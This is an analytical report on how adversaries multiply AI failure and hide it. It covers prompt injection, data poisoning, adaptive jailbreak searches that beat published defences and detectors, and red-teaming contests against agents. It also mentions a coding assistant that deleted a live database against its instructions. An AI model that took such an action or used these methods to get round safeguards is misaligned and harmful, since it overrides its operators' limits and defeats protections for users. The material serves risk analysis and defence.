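# How Adversaries Multiply the Risk of AI Failure: Hostile and Benign Deployment Settings Compared

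## What an adversary changes about the risk of AI failure

AI systems fail both by accident in ordinary use and because someone wants them to fail. Reliability engineers study the accidents, while researchers in adversarial machine learning study deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data. An adversary here is a person, group or state that gains from an AI system's failure and acts to cause or exploit it. An adversary can change both the probability that the system fails harmfully and the probability that anyone notices the failure in time to act, which together make up much of the risk.

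A program that finds and names objects in photographs can sort holiday pictures on a phone, and nobody arranged those pictures to fool it. An army might run much the same program on battlefield images, where crews drape their vehicles in netting and branches so that observers will not recognise them. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how this camouflage affects a detector. They tuned the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged, then tested it on seven of those types. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on 190 pictures of bare vehicles and 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged ones. Most of the vehicles were still in plain view, close up and at ground level, but the detector had difficulty telling one type from another once the camouflage had broken up the outline.

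The detector fell 43.2 points short of a perfect score with camouflage and 13.4 points short without it, but this does not mean that camouflage makes failure about three times as likely. The score is mean average precision, which combines how well the detector names objects with how closely it draws boxes around them, so it is not a count of wrong answers, let alone harmful ones. The test also lacked a full adversary, because the pictures came from the public web and nobody had adjusted the camouflage after watching this detector work. With one detector and a few hundred images, the result supports only the modest claim that camouflage lowers this detector's score considerably even when nobody designed it with the detector in mind.

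### Settings, failures and ways in

A hostile setting is a deployment in which adversaries are a normal part of the environment, while in a benign setting they are rare or absent. The labels describe a system's surroundings, so the same software can move from one setting to the other. For example, a language model that summarises a company's own meeting notes works in a benign setting, but it moves to a hostile one if it starts reading mail from strangers.

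Most real deployments lie somewhere between hostile and benign, so it helps to measure exposure, the share of a system's inputs that an adversary controls. Exposure differs from adversarial pressure, which is the effort, skill and access that adversaries apply. A mail filter may have high exposure because it receives thousands of hostile messages a day, even if little skill goes into each one. A system in a ministry may have low exposure but still receive one hostile document a year that somebody has spent months preparing.

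A harmful failure is a wrong output or action that causes damage. Labeling a beach photograph "desert" is a harmless error, but mistaking an enemy vehicle for a friendly one may get people killed. The failure multiplier is the rate of harmful failures with adversaries present, divided by the rate without them. The miss rate is the share of harmful failures that nobody notices in time to act.

Adversaries reach an AI system by several routes. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a standard vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has modified so that a model misbehaves when it meets it. Camouflage is a crude physical relative. Prompt injection works on language models: an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an email,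 and the system follows them. The opening for it is that the model receives its designer's instructions and the stranger's text joined together. (Vassilev and colleagues call this variety indirect, and call it direct when the user types the attack in.)

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model later misbehaves, often only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small square of white pixels in a picture. The trigger must be rare in normal use, as Vassilev and colleagues note, because otherwise the model would misbehave in front of its ordinary users and arouse suspicion. A successful attack can therefore add failures and make them hard to notice, which is one reason to consider the two odds separately.

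### Nature, and an opponent who chooses

Decision theorists distinguish a game against nature from a game against an intelligent opponent. Nature means anything that causes trouble without intending to, such as worn parts, fog or a careless typist. The failures it causes follow a distribution that people can learn with enough records. Suppose testers draw 10,000 photographs at random from those that users take, and find 10 harmful failures. They can estimate the failure rate at about 0.1%, probably between 0.05% and 0.18%, and the next 10,000 photographs from the same users should produce a similar number of failures. More testing narrows the range, and a repair that works this year will usually work next year.

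When an attacker chooses the inputs, the failure rate in testing no longer predicts the future rate, because the attacker has no reason to choose at random. If the ten failures have something in common, such as a low sun behind the object, an attacker who discovers this can wait for a low sun every time. The 0.1% estimate was correct for random inputs, but that rate no longer matters much. When the defenders fix the low-sun problem, the attacker looks for another, so the estimate keeps changing.

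*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) gave an early account of the difference between accidental failure and failure caused by an adversary. It discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which, for example, a satellite television decoder establishes that a viewer has paid. The paper contrasts Murphy's computer, the familiar machine on which things go wrong by themselves, with Satan's computer, a network under an adversary's control. The answers from such a network may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Protocols of only about two to five messages, published for experts to read, contained serious errors that went undiscovered for twelve years in one case and for seventeen in a protocol Needham had helped design.

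One of their cases concerns a flaw that would hardly ever cause a failure by accident. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip, but did not link it to the account number beside it. A scratch or a stray magnet may make a card unreadable, but it will almost never change one customer's account number into another's. A criminal with a card-encoding machine did this deliberately, without breaking the encryption, and taught others to do the same. After at least two criminal trials and some bad publicity, the bank moved to fully online checks. For a flaw like this, the denominator of the failure multiplier, the chance of accidental failure, is close to zero, and the bank could not have learned of the flaw from any record of past accidents, however long.

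The opponent also doesn't need to be brilliant. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting ordinary blunders in design and management. Unlike a random fault, these criminals could exploit the same blunder repeatedly. *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (Schneier, 2001) makes the same contrast and emphasizes this repetition, describing an adversary who makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time, and then does it again.

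This problem is especially serious for machine learning because it learns from past data. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume that the process generating the data isn't affected by what the analyst does. That assumption is clearly false in spam filtering and fraud detection. Spammers change their messages to get past the filter, so a classifier can get worse quickly after its release.

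The camouflage experiment illustrates both games on a small scale. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to paint artificial camouflage on to training photographs, then trained the detector on a mixture of these and the originals. With the better of two editing models, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, without lowering the score on bare ones. If the camouflage stays the same, this is ordinary progress against nature. But a crew, unlike fog, can change its appearance in response to a new detector, and the gains were uneven. The score rose from 54.1 to 74.2 for foliage and from 60.4 to 74.8 for netting, but fell from 75.4 to 70.9 for multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering that the editing model imitated poorly. Before the retraining, a crew hiding from this detector would have done best with branches. Afterwards, it might do slightly better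 with the multi-spectral covering, though the gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, and the multi-spectral pictures cover four vehicle types where the others cover seven.

### Counting the failures that nobody notices

A simple formula puts the two odds together:

$$\text{unnoticed harmful failures} = \text{uses} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{miss rate}$$

Safety engineers have long used the same kind of formula for hardware. Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage*, a glossary entry that follows the international safety standard IEC 61508, splits dangerous failures into those that automatic diagnostic tests detect and those they miss. The undetected failures equal all dangerous failures multiplied by one minus the coverage, and that multiplier is in effect a miss rate.

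In a hypothetical example, a system is used 10,000 times in a benign setting, where 0.1% of uses end in a harmful failure and 10% of those failures go unnoticed. That gives 10 harmful failures, 1 of them unnoticed. In a hostile setting where the failure rate is 1% and the miss rate is 50%, the same number of uses gives 100 harmful failures, 50 of them unnoticed. If risk means the number of harmful failures that nobody catches, it is fifty times higher in the hostile setting, because there are ten times as many failures and each is five times as likely to be missed.

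The operators' incident log holds 9 failures in the benign setting and 50 in the hostile one, so operators relying on it would conclude that things had become between five and six times worse. In fact, harmful failures rise tenfold, from 10 to 100, and the failures that nobody is dealing with rise fiftyfold, from 1 to 50. The log understates the increase because a higher miss rate, which adds to the damage, also leaves more failures unrecorded.

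### How much of the input is hostile

The example applied a single failure rate to every use. In most deployments an adversary controls only part of the input, and then the overall rate is a weighted average. Write $e$ for exposure, $b$ for the failure rate on ordinary inputs and $a$ for the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the failure the attacker wanted (assume that each such failure is harmful):

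$$\text{overall failure rate} = (1 - e)\,b + e\,a$$

If 1% of inputs are hostile and 10% of those succeed, while ordinary inputs still fail 0.1% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.099% plus 0.1%, or about 0.2%. (The 10% is a placeholder, since measured attack success rates differ a great deal between systems and attackers.) Failure is a hundred times as common on hostile inputs as on ordinary ones, but the overall rate only doubles because most inputs are not hostile. With 1% of inputs hostile, attacks would have to succeed about 90% of the time to produce the tenfold rise in the earlier example.

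The miss rate also affects the results. Suppose operators miss 10% of ordinary failures and 50% of those that attackers cause. The table gives the results for 10,000 uses at several levels of exposure, with all other numbers unchanged.

| Exposure | Harmful failures | Failure multiplier | Unnoticed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 10% | 109 | 10.9 | 51 |
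| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 500 |

When 1% of inputs are attacks, failures double but unnoticed failures rise sixfold, because attacks now cause roughly half of all failures and people tend to miss those. An overall miss rate has to weight each kind of failure by how often it happens, which gives 30% here. Weighting by the share of inputs would give barely more than 10%.

Exposure in this formula means inputs at the time of use, so the formula doesn't describe poisoning well. An attacker who poisons a model during training may later need only a few inputs that carry the trigger. In that case $e$ is tiny and $a$ is close to 1, so the average hardly changes. Whether the average is still the right measure depends on how much harm those few failures can do. The formula counts all harmful failures equally, but an adversary who can choose among them will tend to cause the more harmful ones.

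The factors may also depend on one another. Attackers who often succeed may launch more attacks, which raises exposure. *Assessing risk from intelligent attacks* (Guikema and Aven, 2010) notes that the probability of an attack depends on what the defender has done to manage the risk. An attacker may also prefer the kinds of failure that go unnoticed, in which case the failure rate and the miss rate both rise. The factors can still be multiplied as long as they all come from the same setting. An operator who combines the 1% failure rate from a realistic attack exercise with the 10% miss rate from a quiet year of normal service will expect 10 unnoticed failures in 10,000 uses, but there would be 50 in the hostile setting of the example.

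## How AI systems fail, and are caught failing, without an adversary

The denominator of the failure multiplier is the benign failure rate, which the examples so far set at 0.1% only for illustration. Researchers have measured how often AI systems fail in several settings where hardly anyone wants them to, including driverless taxis, hospital wards and office work. They counted crashes per mile for the taxis, patients whom a model ranked wrongly for the hospital wards, and, for office work, tasks that an agent could do once but not every time. Only the crash figures come close to a count of harmful failures.

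### Failure rates on roads, in hospitals and in offices

Crashes of driverless cars are unusually well documented, because they are hard to overlook and operators in the United States must report them to the government. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Kusano and colleagues used these reports to compare Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers (ADS stands for automated driving system). Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury per mile than human drivers, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A second study, by Kusano and others in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven groups. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

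Insurance claims provide a separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Property damage claims were 88% lower than those for human drivers overall, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower.

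The baseline depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo's cars had about 20 injury crashes in the first study for every 100 that human drivers would have had, but about 45 police-reported crashes for every 100. Both figures include collisions that other road users caused, so they overstate how often the driving software was at fault. They also cover only one company in a few cities, when its fleet was smaller than it is today. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver, about three times the mileage in the 2025 study.

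Baseline performance looks worse in hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an area under the curve of 0.63. This means the model had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

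Epic had reported much better results, but it and the researchers had measured different things. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside checks of the same model have produced scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

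In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84.

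The same study also allows a rough count of the patients the model fails, which is hard to judge from these scores alone. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan, where 4.1% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis, 1,000 patients would include about 41 cases. The model would catch 25 of them, miss 16 and raise false alarms for roughly 160 patients without sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where sepsis was rarer, the same calculation gives 7 missed cases and about 40 false alarms. A missed case is an error by the model, but it may harm nobody, since a doctor can recognise sepsis without the model. The study was not designed to measure deaths or other outcomes, so it gives no rate of harmful failure.

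Office work increasingly involves AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a database. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They left deliberate attacks out of the study, so it describes a benign setting. The agents did 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking, and 165 general-assistant tasks that called for web browsing and handling files. Each agent tried each task five times under the same conditions. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, the measure of consistency is

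$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

An agent scores 1 for consistency on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time. It scores 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and it improved much less over the two years than accuracy did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to do a task.

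*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports how consistently one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, completes tasks by operating a computer through its screen. Over ten attempts per task, the agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but all ten times on only about 36%. An office that tried the agent once on each task would see a success rate between the two, and would not learn which tasks the agent could reliably complete.

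Most of these failures are harmless in themselves, such as an agent leaving a form unfinished. To find the harmful ones, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check the customer-service runs for breaches of four rules. The most common breach was a wrong charge or refund. Serious breaches were rare, and the newest models committed far fewer breaches of any kind than the older ones. But serious breaches also occur outside the laboratory. The paper cites a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it.

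### Failures that come in clusters

The range around the earlier 0.1% estimate assumed that failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance of another. The results for the GPT-5 agent show that this is often false even without an adversary. The agent succeeded on all ten attempts at 36% of tasks, failed all ten at about 22%, and had mixed results on the remaining 42%. If it had the same chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would need a success rate of about 90% per attempt to succeed ten times in a row on 36% of tasks, and it would then almost never fail the same task ten times.

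Different agents may also fail on the same tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on multi-stage analytical tasks and compared the 13 that had tried each task three times, including one running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent got only 11% of the tasks right all three times. A company that has a second agent check the first one's work might gain little on tasks like these.

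In hospitals, failures cluster by type of patient and by site. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network, where the first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses at once. When hundreds of hospitals use the same model, its weakness with very sick patients appears in all of them at once. The score at which the second version caught 60% of cases also differed by site, at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, day after day, for the same reason.

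Failures also cluster in time. Engineers use the word drift for a change in a model's inputs that makes its training less relevant. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, which draws on interviews with people who work on hospital AI, lists causes that involve no malice, such as a shift in how common a disease is, a new treatment guideline or a switch of laboratory equipment. A new blood analyser affects every patient whose sample goes through it, from the day the laboratory turns it on.

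Office agents face similar changes when someone moves a database or updates a tool. Rabanser and colleagues simulated some of these changes by renaming and reordering the fields that the tools returned, and most models coped well. Many coped less well when the researchers reworded the instruction without changing the task, a surprising weakness in systems that take instructions in ordinary language. If a company rewrites its agents' standard instructions, it may change the results on thousands of tasks at once.

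Clustered failures can distort the baseline, as a hypothetical example shows. Two systems each handle 10,000 uses a month and average 10 harmful failures a month. In the first system the failures are scattered. In the second, a faulty software update causes 100 failures in one month out of every ten, and the other months have none. A tester who samples a single month of the second system will usually find no failures, which would make any multiplier infinite. One time in ten, the tester will find 100 failures and estimate the benign rate at 1%. If the hostile rate were also 1%, the calculated multiplier would be 1, although the true value is 10. The remedy is to test for longer and across more sites and software versions.

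### How benign failures come to light

Without an adversary, nobody is trying to hide the failure, and the people it affects, such as a passenger in a crash or a customer with a wrong bill, often have a reason to report it. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people such as engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in these services. When a monitor did raise an alarm, it was false 11% of the time. The 38.3% figure suggests that an operator relying on monitors alone would have learned of many faults late or never, though it is not a miss rate, since somebody eventually noticed every incident in the study.

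Harm that is thinly spread is harder to notice. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that developers and operators may have no way to detect it, so it comes to light only if the people affected report it. They also find no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, although older high-risk industries collect them routinely. With refunds, a customer who receives too little will probably complain, while one who receives too much has less reason to. The complaints on file would then be mostly about underpayments, even if the agent overpaid just as often.

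Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. The average confidence was closer to the actual success rate in recent models than in older ones. On the general-assistant tasks, however, recent models were not noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. A supervisor who reviewed only the low-confidence answers would therefore still miss many of the wrong ones.

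Hospitals record what happens to their patients, but someone has to compare those outcomes with an AI tool's predictions to find its failures. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. Tools can also stay in use for years after their faults are known. Outside researchers published the first Epic model's poor results in 2021, and Epic released a replacement in 2022. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025, according to Epic's own figures, reported in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues.

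Even a careful audit can miss the worst cases. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had suspected an infection and responded by ordering a culture and giving antibiotics, among other criteria. If both the model and the doctors overlooked a patient's sepsis and the patient was never treated, the data would show that patient as not having sepsis. The study therefore can't give a miss rate for these failures, which matter most. The alarms may also have prompted doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. This second effect was probably small, because the study found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live.

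So benign settings do not all have low miss rates. The 10% miss rate in the earlier example may be a reasonable or even high estimate for taxi crashes, but it could be far too low for a scoring model that nobody audits. Where ordinary failures already go unnoticed, an adversary can't raise the miss rate as much, and the ratio between the hostile and benign settings will look smaller than it would if the benign system were well monitored.

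### What incident databases record about intent

Of the public records of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database comes closest to showing how many had a hostile cause. It is built from news articles and submissions, and it includes near harm as well as actual harm. It displays labels that an automated process assigned using categories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A July 2026 copy of the database had the following counts by intent.

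| Intent | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Other | 12 | 1% |

In these categories, "intentional" covers any harm that is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whoever pursues it. If a fraudster clones a voice to rob a pensioner, the incident is intentional, but no AI system has failed, because the voice generator did what the fraudster wanted. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the 988 incidents. Attacks on AI systems are a subcategory of "Privacy & Security", a domain with only 76 incidents (8%) in total. Some attacks may be filed under other headings, so 8% is not a firm upper limit, but the 42% figure clearly covers much more than adversaries making AI fail.

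A larger tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, has the same difficulty. It uses a language model to sort 1,600 incidents from the same database by cause and severity. In its data, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share involving fraud and manipulation. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. The growth in deliberate harm may therefore come more from easily made fakes than from attacks on AI systems. The initiative describes these trends as indicative, because reporting is voluntary and the labels have not been fully checked.

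The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a third collection, also drawn from news reports. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it counts events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm. This definition covers both fraud and malfunctions, so someone would have to sort the events again to find out how many involved intentional harm.

Even perfect labels would not give a multiplier, which compares only how often harm occurs per use. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count also depends on the amount of use and how likely people are to report harm. Suppose, unrealistically, that all 416 intentional incidents were attacks on AI systems, that the 560 others were accidents, and that both kinds were equally likely to be reported. If attacks made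 up half of all uses, harm would be about 0.7 times as frequent under attack as in ordinary use. If they made up 1% of uses, it would be more than 70 times as frequent. The counts cannot show which result is closer to the truth, because figures on the amount of use do not exist or are not public for most kinds of AI harm.

How likely people are to report a failure is also poorly known. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based collections contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread ones. A chatbot that strangers have provoked into producing abuse makes a better story than a risk score that is slightly wrong for thousands of patients. Companies could fill some of the gap from their own logs, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that developers have little incentive to share what they find.

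Counting even a single kind of harm can go badly wrong. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot conversations that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, which described two cases. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which a language model estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A few entries like that one can make up most of the total, and they depend on what a company decides to publish.

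### Tay and XiaoIce

Microsoft released two roughly similar chatbots in different settings, which allows a more direct, if imperfect, comparison. It released the first, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* quotes a press account saying that millions of young Chinese exchanged messages with it on their phones, often when they were heartbroken or had lost a job. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that posted in English on Twitter. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

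Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), writing that in Tay's first 24 hours online "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay" (reprinted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). He said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one, though, as Fortune (2016) noted, he did not explain what the oversight was. By his account, this was an attack rather than an accident, since Microsoft had thought about misuse in advance and a group of users found something it had missed. But this is Microsoft's account of its own failure, and it is more comfortable for a company to blame a coordinated attack than to admit that ordinary users could have caused the same result.

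XiaoIce had been running for well over a year by then, and Fortune reported that it was chatting with 15 million people. Its contrast with Tay is limited evidence that adversaries made the difference, because the two programs were similar but not identical, and their surroundings differed in more than the number of hostile users. The languages and cultures were different, and Chinese platforms had to police speech more strictly than Twitter did. Tay's audience was also public, which gave pranksters a reason to attack and let journalists see the result within hours. Much of what XiaoIce wrote went to one person's phone, where an offensive reply might never have reached anyone else.

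## How searching for weak points raises the failure rate

The people who provoked Tay could read its replies and try something else. Anyone who can do that doesn't need to know in advance where a system is weak. They send an input, keep whatever brought the system closer to failing, change it and try again. After enough rounds, they may have an input that makes the system fail almost every time, even if ordinary users rarely encounter the fault.

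The number of tries an attacker needs depends on how much the system's responses reveal. Suppose an attack has to get four things right, and a random guess gets each of them right one time in ten. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attack worked, all four guesses have to be right at once, which happens about once in 10,000 tries. If the responses show which parts worked, the attacker can work out one part at a time, in about ten tries each, and finish after about 40. Ordinary users, who aren't searching, would still hit the fault only once in 10,000 uses.

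*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in four kinds of attack on language models. Attackers with a copy of the model can calculate from its internal values which changes to the input would help most. Attackers can also train a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it for attacks that get further, or use a program that keeps a pool of attacks and makes new ones from the best. Finally, people can revise attacks themselves after reading the model's responses. The calculation method is still unreliable on language models because small changes in wording can affect the response unpredictably, and Nasr and colleagues recommend the other three.

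An attack that goes through this loop is called adaptive, while one that the attacker reuses unchanged is called static. Developers have mostly tested their defences with static attacks, often taken from public collections of inputs that worked on an earlier model.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, choosing for each defence the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk a model into breaking its developer's rules. The designers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

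Two of the defences only change the text that the model receives. One marks which parts to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows it. Static attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive search. The model had been trained on examples of attacks, and the resistance it learned did not carry over to attacks of a different kind.

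Four of the defences were detectors, separate models that screen text and block whatever looks like an attack. The search beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office messages, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. The search received the detector's confidence score after every try, an advantage an outsider might lack. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

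Knowing how a defence works also helps the attacker. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request to check whether the material contains instructions to the model. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this check, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. People may therefore still break a defence that survives automated testing. Because the contest compared a crowd with a single program, it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program.

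These results show what a determined attacker can do, but not how hard it is. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, reasoning that a defence shouldn't count as strong if a day on a cluster of processors can break it. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because they tested each one on the tasks its designers had used.

### Static and adaptive attacks on newer models

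More recent models resist attacks much better, at least when the attacker's effort is limited. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The static attacks disguised each request with fixed templates, such as an encoding or a role-play frame. The strongest adaptive attack was a tree search, in which an attacking model writes several versions of a request, drops the least successful and builds on the rest. Franco also tried one-shot persuasion, where the attacking model rewrites the request once and never sees the response. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judging models rated the result harmful.

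| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded on 667 of 7,826 requests, at least eight times as many as templates did. Templates had 80 successes, so they succeeded on at most 80 requests, or 1.0%. The gap in success rates per attempt is larger, about fiftyfold (8.52% against 0.17%), because Franco tried six templates on every request and counted each as a separate attempt, while tree search counted as one attempt per request.

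One tree-search attempt also contains many queries. Franco's search went three levels deep, kept up to four versions of the prompt at each level and wrote three variants of each. Starting from a single prompt, that allows up to about 24 queries (3, then 9, then 12), which all count as one attempt. Some of the advantage of adaptive attacks in the table therefore comes from trying more often.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst. Over tree search and persuasion combined, the attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time against it, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though that change is unlikely to explain the whole rise in successful persuasion attacks. Fable 5's low rate was partly due to its empty responses to 44% of the attempts. On the attempts it answered, tree search succeeded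 about as often as against Opus 4.8 (9.7% versus 10.1%).

### The chance of at least one success

Many attackers need only one success, so the success rate of a single try can give a misleading impression of safety. Let $q$ be the chance that one try succeeds. The try fails with probability $1-q$, and if the tries are independent, $k$ of them all fail with probability $(1-q)^k$. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

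$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q$ at 0.5%, an attacker has a 39% chance of success within 100 tries and a chance above 99% within 1,000.

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

A defence that cuts an attack's chance of success from 5% to 0.5% per try removes nine tenths of the successes, which is excellent against a static attack that arrives once. An attacker who keeps trying can still reach a 40% chance of getting in, but needs about 100 tries instead of 10. Whether that helps depends on how much time and effort each try takes. The attacker will hardly notice the extra tries if a program can make each one in a second, but may give up if each one requires opening a new bank account.

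### How far the formula holds

Independent tries with a constant $q$ describe a search poorly. Attackers learn as they go, which should raise $q$. But if an approach can't work, a thousand variants of it will probably all fail.

In Franco's tree search, the first level used at most 3 of the 24 queries but produced slightly more than half of the successes against both Fable models. If every query had the same chance of success, that level would have produced roughly an eighth. Some requests succeeded almost at once and most of the others failed at all three levels, which suggests that an attacker would often do better to try a different request than to keep revising the same one.

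*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports much more data, from a contest that Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute held in 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, trying, for example, to make them leak private data or take a forbidden action. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a 97% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

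An average $q$ of 3.4% would give an attacker a 97% chance of success after 100 tries only if every target were equally difficult, and they weren't. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7%. (These rates are higher than 3.4% because a session can include several attempts.) Suppose, as an extreme case, that half the targets had a $q$ of 6.8% and the other half could not fail. The average would still be 3.4%, but an attacker facing a random target would have only about a 50% chance of success after 100 tries. Using an average $q$ exaggerates the effect of repeated attempts whenever targets differ in this way.

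In the contest, though, participants eventually made all 22 models break their rules in every scenario the organisers had set. The number of attempts makes this less surprising. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, there were at most 968 combinations, or around 1,900 attempts for each if participants spread their efforts evenly. With that many attempts, even a $q$ of 0.25% gives a 99% chance of at least one success.

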